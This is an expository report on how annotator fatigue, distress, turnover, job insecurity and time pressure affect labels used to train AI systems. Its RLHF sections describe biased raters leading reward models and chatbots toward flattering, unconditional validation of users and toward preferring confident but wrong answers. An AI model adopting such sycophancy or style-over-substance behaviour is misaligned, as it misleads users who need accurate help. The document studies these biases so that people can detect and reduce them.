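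A client could test a rule's effect in a pilot by giving one group of annotators the rule and another group only the general standard. The rule determines the labels for items on which the first group agrees and the second splits. The client could read those items to see whether the rule settles a technicality, like the handrail, or overrides opinions the client was paying to collect.

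## Do fatigue and distress change the labels people give?

A pilot shows how people apply a rule soon after reading it. Hours or months later, the same people may apply it differently because they are tired, used to the material or upset by it. Each cause should produce its own pattern of mistakes, and some patterns are hard to see in an average accuracy score.

### Tiredness, habit and avoidance

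Suppose an annotator sorts posts into harmful and harmless, flagging those that seem harmful enough to her. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well she can tell the two kinds of post apart and how harmful a post must seem before she flags it.

Tiredness mainly makes annotators pay less attention and guess more often. Repeated exposure to harmful content may raise their threshold for labeling something harmful. After a morning of reading death threats, an annotator may no longer consider an ordinary insult harmful, even though she is reading as carefully as before.

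The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmful. The annotator's impressions of harmful and harmless posts follow two bell curves whose centers are two standard deviations apart. Her threshold starts halfway between the centers and is half a standard deviation higher in the last row.

| The annotator's state | Harmful posts caught, of 100 | Harmless posts flagged, of 900 | Overall accuracy |
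|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84 | 143 | 84% |
| Tired, flips a coin on one post in five | 77 | 204 | 77% |
| Tired, answers "harmless" on one post in five | 67 | 114 | 85% |
| Alert, with a higher threshold | 69 | 60 | 91% |

Only the coin flips lower her overall accuracy. In the last two rows, she misses about twice as many harmful posts as when she was fresh, but her accuracy rises because most posts are harmless. A vendor judging her by overall accuracy would think she had improved.

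A tired annotator and a hardened one may both label too many threatening posts "harmless", but they make mistakes on different posts. If the tired annotator answers "harmless" without reading, she misses blatant threats as often as borderline ones. If the hardened annotator's threshold for calling a post harmful has risen, she still catches blatant threats and mainly misses borderline cases. Both errors are systematic, so averaging labels from equally tired or equally hardened annotators wouldn't remove them.

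Distress can lead an annotator to avoid the material by looking away, stopping a video early or skipping it. Her mistakes would then cluster on the most disturbing items, while her routine work would be unaffected. She might correctly mark a beating as violent after two seconds but miss the caption showing that it is news footage. If annotators can skip such items, the labels will come only from people who can bear to watch them, and those people may judge them differently.

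### Changes over the course of a task

In laboratory studies of sustained monitoring, people watching a screen for rare signals typically miss more of them as the session goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Part of it can come from a growing reluctance to report a signal, which is hard to separate from poor attention even in the laboratory. Annotation is less monotonous than watching a screen, since every item requires an answer.

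In a follow-up to the experiment on one-screen and two-screen layouts, Beck looked for a similar change in hate-speech labelling. Annotators became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items, although Beck describes the effect as small.

A higher threshold would explain this result, but so would tired annotators choosing the answer that took the least thought. Practice could also have contributed, if people learned to tell ordinary swearing from hate. We can't conclude from the decline that the later labels were worse without knowing which labels were right. The change was small within one research task, but it could be larger over a full working day or several months of similar posts.

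*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which also varied the labelling screen, found that the screen's design affected both the labels and the performance of models trained on them. The paper is inconsistent about fatigue, stating first that the researchers had not yet tested for it and later that the results suggest it exists. Only the first statement fits the study's design. The paper sensibly proposes looking for fatigue in mouse movements and response times, which could show whether annotators stop reading before their labels change.

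The order of items can affect labels even when nobody is tired. In three crowdsourced datasets, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that an item's label depended partly on the item before it (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). Someone who has just flagged three posts may hesitate to flag a fourth because it feels like too many in a row. A mediocre translation may score higher after a terrible one. Crowdsourced tasks often show every worker the same items in the same order, which makes this error systematic. If each annotator gets a different order, the same item won't always follow a terrible one or come last in the session.

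Researchers can measure drift directly by including some items twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who labelled antitheses in research papers and could choose "annoying" as a label. The first annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, and the second on 67. The first switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so their inconsistency was mostly random with respect to that label.

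The second annotator's use of "annoying" for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6 per cent in the first batch to 10.0 per cent in the second. The annotator labelled the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. This looks more like a change of standard between days than tiredness building up within one. Data from two people labelling prose style can't show how often this happens among professional annotators, but a vendor could easily make the same comparison.

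### Psychological harm among moderators

Most evidence on the effects of distressing material comes from content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a platform. Their work resembles labelling harmful content for AI training, though they may see more of it and have stricter quotas. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company, an unusually high response rate for this subject.

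In that survey, 24.4 per cent reported moderate to severe psychological distress, which the paper's abstract rounds up to "over a quarter". A third had scores associated with clinical depression, and 28.8 per cent had low wellbeing. An earlier anonymous survey found moderate to severe distress in 34.6 per cent, but anyone could answer it, and people harmed by the work may have been more likely to.

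Moderators who were exposed daily to content they found distressing scored 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, the harm that comes from witnessing other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, but the extra distress appeared only with daily exposure. People who saw such content weekly or monthly scored 0.2 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly.

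The survey can't show that the content caused the distress. The question was about material that the moderators themselves found distressing, and people who are already anxious may find more material distressing. But the people whom the job harmed most may have left before the survey, which would make the work look safer than it is. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

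*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. Less extreme material can also affect people. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which builds language datasets, that annotators labelling news articles for a relatively benign task had nightmares. It also cites moderators who found constant accuracy checks as stressful as a quota, so some of the distress may come from how vendors manage the work.

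### Do distressed people make more mistakes?

Harm to annotators matters whether or not it affects the data, but evidence of harm doesn't show that their labels got worse. Spence and DeMarco didn't measure accuracy. A third of their respondents said the company's wellbeing service made them more productive, but this was their own opinion, and being more productive doesn't necessarily mean being more accurate. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months during a resilience programme and also relied on their own reports of how they felt.

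In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured both mood and accuracy. They asked 80 people in South Korea to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group saw the comments unaltered. A second saw them with the target of the hatred hidden, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive words. A fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

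The task made participants feel worse. On a scale from −24 to 24, where higher scores mean more good feelings relative to bad ones, the average in the unaltered group fell from 12.0 to about 2. Fatigue rose in all four groups. But Park and colleagues compared only the groups' overall accuracy, which was between 75 and 80 per cent in each. Because mood and fatigue afterwards were also similar across the groups, the comparison can't show whether feeling worse makes people less accurate. Researchers could test this by checking whether participants who became more upset made more mistakes on the later comments, though those people may have differed from the others from the start.

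Interviews in the same study give some support to the idea of a shifting threshold. One participant who read unaltered comments attacking some baseball players began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong. Spence and DeMarco cite an earlier study in which working moderators described becoming desensitised, cynical and detached. These accounts describe a change in attitude, but nobody compared the moderators' labels before and after it.

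None of these studies shows that harmed workers label less accurately. Harm could even improve accuracy on some tasks, since a person who has become more sensitive to violence might catch more of it, while also wrongly flagging harmless pictures. A convincing study would follow new annotators for months, measure their distress regularly and give them the same hidden test items at intervals. It would also have to keep testing those who left or moved to other work. Otherwise, the remaining group could look healthy and accurate only because the worst affected had gone.

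### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who rate chatbot replies for training may, under prolonged strain, come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately, affirm the user's feelings unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and put off practical advice. Suppose a user writes that his partner has left him. One reply spends three paragraphs telling him that his pain is completely justified, while another briefly acknowledges the pain and asks whether he has a friend he could call. A strained rater might choose the first reply more often than she would when rested.

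If strain pushed most raters the same way, the error would be systematic and averaging would not remove it. In one of the paper's illustrations, strain affects 20 per cent of the ratings and raises their chance of favouring the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. Across all ratings, the preference shifts by 3 points, so a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. A thousand more ratings under the same conditions would leave the split at 53–47. Taking the majority vote of five raters would slightly increase the bias, because the comforting reply would win about 56 per cent of the time.

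This can happen even if the raters don't influence each other. If they also share a vendor, a schedule and a run of upsetting prompts, their ratings may be correlated, which creates a separate problem because the data then contain less information than the number of ratings suggests. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings would be about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. This would make the bias harder for the developer to measure, but wouldn't change its average size.

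The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters prefer unconditional comfort more as their total exposure to distressing content grows.
- Models trained on their ratings show the comforting style mainly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice and referrals.
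- On borderline prompts, such as a user mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about the raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four are about chatbots, whose warmth could have other causes. For example, a company may have chosen a warm style because users like it, or written it into the chatbot's standing instructions.

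The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would collect at least five replies to each prompt and repeat the test without the standing instructions. Software would measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings, how much of it does so, and how often it suggests outside help. A pilot would first test whether these measures are reliable and can detect differences between three successive versions of one openly available model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot can't show that raters' strain caused any of those differences.

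The paper reports no data confirming the effect. Its percentages are illustrations, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from moderation and safety labelling, and little of it from people who compare chatbot replies. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since moderators who describe themselves as cynical and detached might find an effusive reply irritating and choose the brisker one. A small experiment could start to settle this by having raters compare replies either before or after an hour of upsetting material, in random order. Another group would spend that hour on equally tiring but neutral work, so that researchers could tell distress from ordinary fatigue.

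### Blurring and softening the material

Some protective measures hide part of what the annotator needs to see. Das and colleagues tested one such measure, blurring, with Mechanical Turk workers who each sorted nine images into sexual, graphic or safe. Some workers saw clear images, others saw a fixed blur, and the rest could remove the blur by moving a slider, clicking on parts of the image or hovering over them with the mouse. Afterwards, the workers said whether doing this as a job would leave them emotionally drained.

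| Display | Accuracy compared with clear images | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Fixed blur made people feel better about the work but greatly reduced their accuracy. Hovering seemed to avoid this trade-off, and it was the only display with significantly lower overall exhaustion than clear images. None of the three adjustable displays differed significantly from clear images in accuracy. More people expected to feel drained by clicking than by the clear images, apparently because clicking was such a nuisance. However, the workers were imagining a job after seeing nine pictures, only some of them disturbing, so their answers are weak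 evidence of how moderators would feel after a month.

Later experiments give less reason to think that blurring helps. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to see clear, blurred or greyscale versions of 32 images, most of them disturbing. Mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount in each group, and unwanted memories of the images were about equally common. People who saw blurred images said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may have reduced any protection from the blurring.

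In a second study, 365 people chose how to view the images. Seven in ten chose clear images, and they had similar changes in mood and anxiety to those who chose blur or greyscale. This is weaker evidence than the random comparison, because people who chose blur or greyscale may have been more sensitive to begin with. We can't settle the effect on accuracy from either study, because Lewitzka and colleagues excluded participants who misjudged too many of the clear-cut images.

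Lewitzka and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with working moderators, who spent two weeks on unaltered images and then two weeks on greyscale or blurred ones. Greyscale increased positive feelings and blurring reduced them, but neither changed negative feelings. The moderators knew about the change and always saw the unaltered images first, so their expectations may explain part of greyscale's benefit. According to Das and colleagues, moderators using greyscale still flagged the most violent images effectively.

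In the experiment by Park and colleagues, softening the comments by paraphrasing them didn't improve annotators' mood or reduce their fatigue, although three-quarters of those asked thought it protected them. Accuracy stayed about the same. The group with the reveal option caught 71 per cent of hateful comments, compared with 62 per cent in the group that saw unaltered comments, but each group had only 20 people and individual results varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

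However, the groups with altered comments rated the hateful ones as significantly less severe, at 3.56 to 3.66 on average, compared with 3.94. Being able to reveal the original words didn't remove the difference. This may not matter to a client who needs only a decision to keep or remove a comment, but one training a model to score severity would get more lenient labels, because the annotators were partly rating the paraphrase.

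### Breaks, rotation and limits

Breaks avoid this problem because they leave the material unchanged. The evidence on what to show annotators during them is mixed. Park and colleagues cite one study in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people annotating car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing pictures had no effect on people moderating sexist and racist text. The studies involved different breaks and different work, and neither result shows whether the labels improved. A break could reduce tiredness without changing an annotator's threshold that has shifted over months.

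The evidence on counselling has a similar gap. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. This might mean that fear of being overheard by an employer keeps people from getting help, or that distressed people trust their employer less.

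The survey tentatively supports trying rotation, since people who saw distressing content weekly or monthly had about the same wellbeing as those who rarely saw it. If the exposure caused the distress, giving someone several days a week without such content might help more than cutting an hour from every shift. But rotation also exposes more people to the content.

Rotation could also affect the data on the next task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that someone who moves from safety labelling to comparing chatbot replies might still be under strain from the earlier work. A vendor could check by giving returning annotators a set of neutral items between the two jobs and comparing their first day's preference ratings with those from a later week. The prompts would have to be equally upsetting in both periods, or a change in the material could be mistaken for a change in the rater.

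## What is lost when annotators are insecure and leave?

When an annotator leaves the vendor, the project loses much of what she knows about it, whereas an annotator who rotates to other work can still return or answer a colleague's questions. How much data quality drops after she leaves depends on how long her replacement takes to learn the same things, which varies greatly between tasks.

### What an experienced annotator knows

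Written guidelines contain only part of what annotators learn. Suppose a team labelling entrances asks the client whether a portable ramp counts as barrier-free, and the client says no in a chat message. Everyone on the team that day knows the ruling, but someone who joins a month later won't unless a colleague tells her or adds it to the guidelines.

Experienced annotators also know which words in a dataset are easy to mislabel. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) gives several examples from the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words whose annotators marked each word's part of speech. They had to tag "one" as a noun in phrases such as "the one". An older collection always treated it as a number, so anyone who had worked on that collection could easily get it wrong. "Outspoken" is normally an adjective, but in "Grant can be outspoken—but not by anyone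 I know" it is a verb form.

Guidelines change too. Until November 1992, the Treebank's tag for a singular proper noun was NP, which was also its label for a noun phrase. The project then renamed the tag NNP to prevent confusion. A new annotator who consulted an older file would need to know about the change.

### A team that keeps losing people

In this invented example, a new annotator gets 75 per cent of her labels right in her first month. She can reach at most 90 per cent, and her gap to that limit halves every month, so she gets 82.5 per cent right in her second month and 86.3 per cent in her third. A team whose members never leave will end up at about 90 per cent.

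Now suppose that a share p of the team, chosen at random, leaves at the end of each month, and the vendor replaces them immediately. Once this has gone on for a while, a share p of the team is always in its first month, p(1 − p) in its second, p(1 − p)² in its third, and so on. The team's average accuracy, in per cent, is

90 − 15p / (1 − h(1 − p))

Here h is the share of the gap that remains after each month of practice. It is 0.5 if the gap halves and 0.75 on a harder task where the gap shrinks by a quarter.

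| Share of the team leaving each month | Accuracy if the gap halves each month | Accuracy if the gap shrinks by a quarter each month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| 10% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 81.4% | 79.1% |

With the faster learning curve and a fifth of the team leaving each month, the team makes 150 errors per 1,000 labels instead of 100. This gap lasts as long as the project runs. Many of the extra errors may also be systematic, because newcomers will tend to have missed the same rulings.

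The result depends on who leaves. Turnover could raise a vendor's average accuracy if the vendor is removing its least accurate annotators, but a vendor that loses its best people to better jobs would do worse than the figures in the table.

### How quickly annotators learn

The Treebank's annotators learned to correct part-of-speech tags in under a month at 15 hours a week. Marking grammatical structure took longer to learn. Marcus reports in *Very Large Annotated Database of American English* that annotators correcting a program's full output managed 100 to 200 words an hour after three weeks and 400 to 500 after two months.

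These figures measure speed rather than accuracy, but a slow newcomer may also become inaccurate if she has to meet the same target as everyone else. An annotator who can carefully correct 150 words an hour would have to skip most of her checks to reach 450.

Accuracy also improved with practice in *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023). Without suggested labels, annotators' F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, rose by 6.79 points between training and the last three rounds. Suggestions added 3.27 points in the first three rounds but only 0.41 in the last three. A vendor with high turnover might therefore use suggestions to partly make up for inexperience, although annotators may also copy incorrect suggestions.

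The gains are less clear on a more subjective task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (*How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 2026) asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes, and annotators became more confident. Agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the ten psychologists and communication experts, but barely changed among the teachers, parents and teenagers.

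Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the earlier or later labels were more useful for teaching a model to find the techniques. Given 30 labelled examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. There was no clear gain when the researchers accepted techniques marked by two of the five annotators instead of requiring three. The same annotators produced the test labels midway through the project, so the model may have learned the team's settled habits rather than a more accurate reading. A question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may also explain some of the change.

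Annotators learn partly from other people's corrections. In *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), an expert reviewed 100 memes a week that a team had labelled for persuasion techniques, then discussed the errors with the team. The team made significantly fewer errors from the third week onwards than in the first week, before it had received any feedback. Wrongly applied labels spiked occasionally but fell quickly after the expert discussed them, while missed techniques remained common throughout. The study had no comparison team working without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, anyone who joined late would have missed the earlier discussions.

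Workers may improve very little with practice on simple tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. The projects lasted three to nine months and produced about nine million annotations. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy barely changed.

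| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of her last tasks with an average error of only 3.4 per cent. If newcomers work as well at the start as they do later, replacing people does little harm to the data. But these workers needed little training and already had approval ratings of at least 95 per cent. They also had up to two and a half hours for a four-minute task. Chatbot raters with long guidelines and strict target times may have much more to learn.

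### What happens when teams change

A new annotator can learn to match an existing team if the vendor allows enough time. Three annotators began labelling 15,692 tweets for *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), and one left about halfway through. The replacement practised on tweets the others had already labelled, discussed any disagreements with a researcher, and began regular work only after reaching the reliability of the original three. This was one replacement on a small research project, but it shows that a good handover needs the old labels and someone who can explain them.

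Replacements may also differ from the people they replace. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, later recruits passed fewer quality checks and took longer in training than earlier recruits. The researchers didn't know why, but the keenest or most skilled people on a platform may take a task first, which would make each round of recruitment harder than the last.

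Vendors can respond to turnover by checking labels more. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) suggests that a crowd with high turnover may need intensive checks for the whole project, however good its labels are. Some of the effect of losing annotators would then be higher spending on checks instead of worse data.

The strongest evidence that turnover lowers quality comes from a factory in China, where 44 assembly lines made the same mobile device with an average of about 300 workers on each. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) traced nearly 50 million of these devices to the line and week in which they were made, then counted how many needed repair or replacement over at least four years.

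Workers tended to wait for their monthly pay before quitting, so turnover averaged 2.9 per cent in the week before the pay week and 9.3 per cent in the week after it. Devices made in the high-turnover week were 10.2 per cent more likely to fail than those made in the low-turnover one. Moon and colleagues used the pay cycle to separate the effect of turnover from other influences, such as workload, and estimated that each extra percentage point of weekly turnover made failures 0.74 to 0.79 per cent more common.

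Payday might affect workmanship in other ways, such as by distracting the workers who stay, so Moon and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks after payday. Lines that lost more workers still made less reliable devices, but the effect was smaller, with failures rising by 0.21 to 0.44 per cent for each additional percentage point of turnover. These are relative increases. The absolute increase is unknown because the researchers disguised the firm's failure rates.

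Every device had passed automated tests during assembly, so the factory's quality control missed these faults. Something similar could happen in annotation if newcomers pass the gold questions but get the unusual items wrong. The effect may differ in size, however. Annotators usually work alone, so a departure disrupts their colleagues less than it would on an assembly line. But factories simplify each step to make it quick to learn, which is hard to do for judging hate speech.

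Moon and colleagues also cite research on turnover in call centres, shops and teaching hospitals. They describe it as work on productivity and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had linked turnover to product reliability before.

### How abruptly annotators lose their work

More than 200 contractors who rated and edited answers for Google's Gemini and AI Overviews lost their jobs in August 2025, in at least two rounds of cuts, according to Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025). The largest number worked for GlobalLogic. One of them said "I was just cut off", in a WIRED report that Goreja (2025) summarised for Business Standard.

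The next month, xAI laid off at least 500 of the annotators who helped develop its chatbot, Grok. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) attributes the figure to Business Insider, which had seen messages about the cuts. The team of about 1,500 lost a third of its members, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. The annotators learned of the plan by email on a Friday evening, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Engadget also relies on Business Insider, so its report doesn't independently confirm the number.

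In April 2026, Sama announced layoffs affecting 1,108 employees after Meta ended its contract with the Nairobi office (Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, 2026). Sama issued the notice on 16 April and expected the layoffs to take effect later that month, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Most of these employees worked on the cancelled project.

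None of these reports measures data quality. A layoff makes the data worse if people who know less about the work take it over, but not if the work stops. The reports don't establish how often less knowledgeable people took over.

In the earlier example, replacing a third of an experienced team at once would lower average accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent in the first month and leave it at 87.5 per cent in the second. If the client moved the project to an entirely new team, accuracy would start at 75 per cent and reach 88.1 per cent only in the fourth month. After an abrupt cut, there might also be nobody left to explain the old labels.

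The cuts at xAI could have improved some of its data, because the company planned to hire more specialists in fields such as medicine and coding. A doctor who is new to the project may judge a medical answer better than an experienced generalist, though specialists would still have to learn the project's rules.

### Insecurity among those who stay

Annotators who keep their jobs may become less willing to report problems. Suppose an annotator earns $600 a week and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that complaining about a bad guideline will cost her the job. If she would need ten weeks to find another, complaining costs her an average of $120 in lost wages, while most of the benefit goes to the client. Staying quiet makes sense for her even if the guideline is producing hundreds of wrong labels and there is a feedback channel for reporting it.

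Some annotators believe that people lose their jobs for speaking up. Goreja reports that many of the Google contractors said the layoffs were connected to their efforts to raise concerns about pay, job security and working conditions. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after newspapers reported workers' complaints about private footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

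The timing doesn't prove that the complaints caused Meta's decision, and the contractors' account is an allegation. But annotators who believe such accounts may keep quiet even if the accounts are false. It is less certain that they would also stop asking about unclear guidelines, because these disputes were about pay, conditions and privacy.

Insecurity can also make learning the job less worthwhile. An annotator who expects a project to last two weeks has little reason to spend ten unpaid hours studying its guidelines, even if she would do so for a job lasting a year.

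Fear of losing work may make people try harder, which would explain why Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found more typos when their pay was not guaranteed. But when Hata and colleagues randomly varied the accuracy required for acceptance in an experiment with 1,134 workers, people worked at about the same quality whatever the threshold. Those who fell short of a high threshold often left, so the risk of rejection seems to have affected who stayed more than how carefully they worked.

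An annotator who fears removal has good reason to be careful on anything the vendor might check, and to avoid drawing attention to mistakes in the guidelines. Insecurity could therefore improve her accuracy on gold questions while unreported errors spread through the rest of the data.

Researchers could test this by randomly giving annotators either a three-month guarantee of work or a contract renewed each week, with the same pay and targets. They could put a deliberate contradiction in the guidelines and compare how many people in each group reported it, as well as how accurately each group labelled ordinary items.

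### The case for new annotators

Long experience can make people's work more repetitive. In the image descriptions Hata and colleagues studied, the share of distinct word pairs in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4 per cent at the start of a worker's time on the project to 78.4 per cent at the end. Accuracy stayed high, but a model trained on the later descriptions would learn from slightly less varied language. New workers would presumably phrase their descriptions differently.

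Experienced annotators may also slip into habits when they choose labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. They gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on, especially from the fifth batch, when agreement between them also fell most sharply. Haste doesn't seem to explain the fall, because their speed increased most between the first two batches, without any loss of agreement.

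Longer runs could mean that the annotators had stopped considering each tweet separately, or that the later batches contained more similar tweets in a row. The study didn't replace the annotators, so it can't show whether new ones would have done better.

In another study, experience broadened annotators' answers. When Markiewicz and colleagues asked people to describe the possible consequences of giving in to social influence, 44.2 per cent of the descriptions took a broader view the second time and 22.8 per cent a narrower one. The experts also listed more consequences, with the average rising from 2.28 to 3.27 per dialogue. A language model first coded the descriptions for breadth and the researchers checked the results, so the percentages depend partly on the model's coding.

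A client that wants a variety of opinions doesn't need high turnover, because it can get labels from more people at once. To learn which condolence messages people find kinder, it could hire 200 part-time raters for a year instead of 20 full-time raters who are replaced every month. However, each part-time rater would get less practice than someone on a small team that stays. That matters little when the client only wants the rater's opinion, but on a task with long guidelines and many unwritten rulings, the small team would probably make fewer mistakes.

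## Do rushed raters teach reward models to prefer superficial features?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened. One reply gives the correct year, 1869, in one sentence. The other describes the canal's history in three confident paragraphs but gives 1859, the year digging began. A rater with ten minutes can look up the date, but a rater with one minute may choose the longer reply because it looks more thorough.

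Four things have to happen before that kind of choice changes what users see. Hurried raters have to rely on length, confidence or fluent writing more than unhurried raters do. Their labels have to favor these features overall instead of cancelling out. The reward model has to learn this preference, and training the chatbot against that reward model has to strengthen it. There is good evidence for some of these steps, but little on the effect of haste itself.

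### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for predicting the winner of a comparison. Each answer gets a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. If A leads by 1, it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 2, it is 88 per cent. During training, a program adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a share p of many raters chose A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(p / (1 − p)).

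In this invented example, careful raters choose a short correct answer over a long wrong one 90 per cent of the time, and rushed raters do so 35 per cent of the time. With only careful raters, the gap is 2.20 in favour of the correct answer. If rushed raters give 40 per cent of the ratings, the correct answer's share falls to 68 per cent and the gap to 0.75. The last column shows the gap if rushed raters flipped a coin instead.

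| Ratings from rushed raters | Share choosing the correct answer | Reward gap in its favour | Gap if rushed raters flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 79% | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 40% | 68% | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 46% | −0.16 | 0.32 |

When rushed raters supply more than about 73 per cent of the ratings, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher than the right one. Ratings chosen by coin flip add random errors, which shrink the gap between the two scores but never reverse it.

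Some versions of the formula allow for raters of different ability. One, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), multiplies the gap between the scores by a number for the rater's ability. A rater with zero ability guesses, and a better rater notices smaller differences. Label quality then depends on ability squared times the variance in the quality of the answers. When that product rises from 2 to 10, the paper's measure of label quality rises from 0.73 to 0.84, whether the raters improved or the answers became more varied. A developer with hurried raters could therefore give them pairs that differ more. But no rater in this model prefers the worse answer more than half the time, so the model can't describe the rushed raters in the example.

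*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.) points out that mainstream reward models assume people's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, but this offers no protection if the labels are biased, because it uses the same labels.

### Do hurried raters go by appearances?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer in an authoritative or a cautious style, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

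The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also reported more errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. Other crowdworkers' scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, but good answers may also simply sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence of bias, although the researchers weren't entirely neutral judges.

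Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how length and fluency affect raters' choices. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, some with deliberate errors, and edited the answers where necessary. On Mechanical Turk, 377 US crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, as did 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and rely on a formula of the same form as Bradley-Terry.

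| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| About 100 words, correct but ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 |
| About 100 words, several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| About 50 words, correct | 970 | 1029 |

Based on these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one 58 per cent of the time, and experts would do so 31 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. Crowdworkers were almost indifferent between fluent answers with major errors and ungrammatical answers without them, while experts would choose the ungrammatical answers 78 per cent of the time. If a developer combined the two groups' ratings, the long answer with major errors would be preferred overall once crowdworkers supplied more than about 70 per cent of them.

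However, the experts differed from the crowdworkers in much more than speed. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering, but the experiment didn't vary the time allowed. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less certain.

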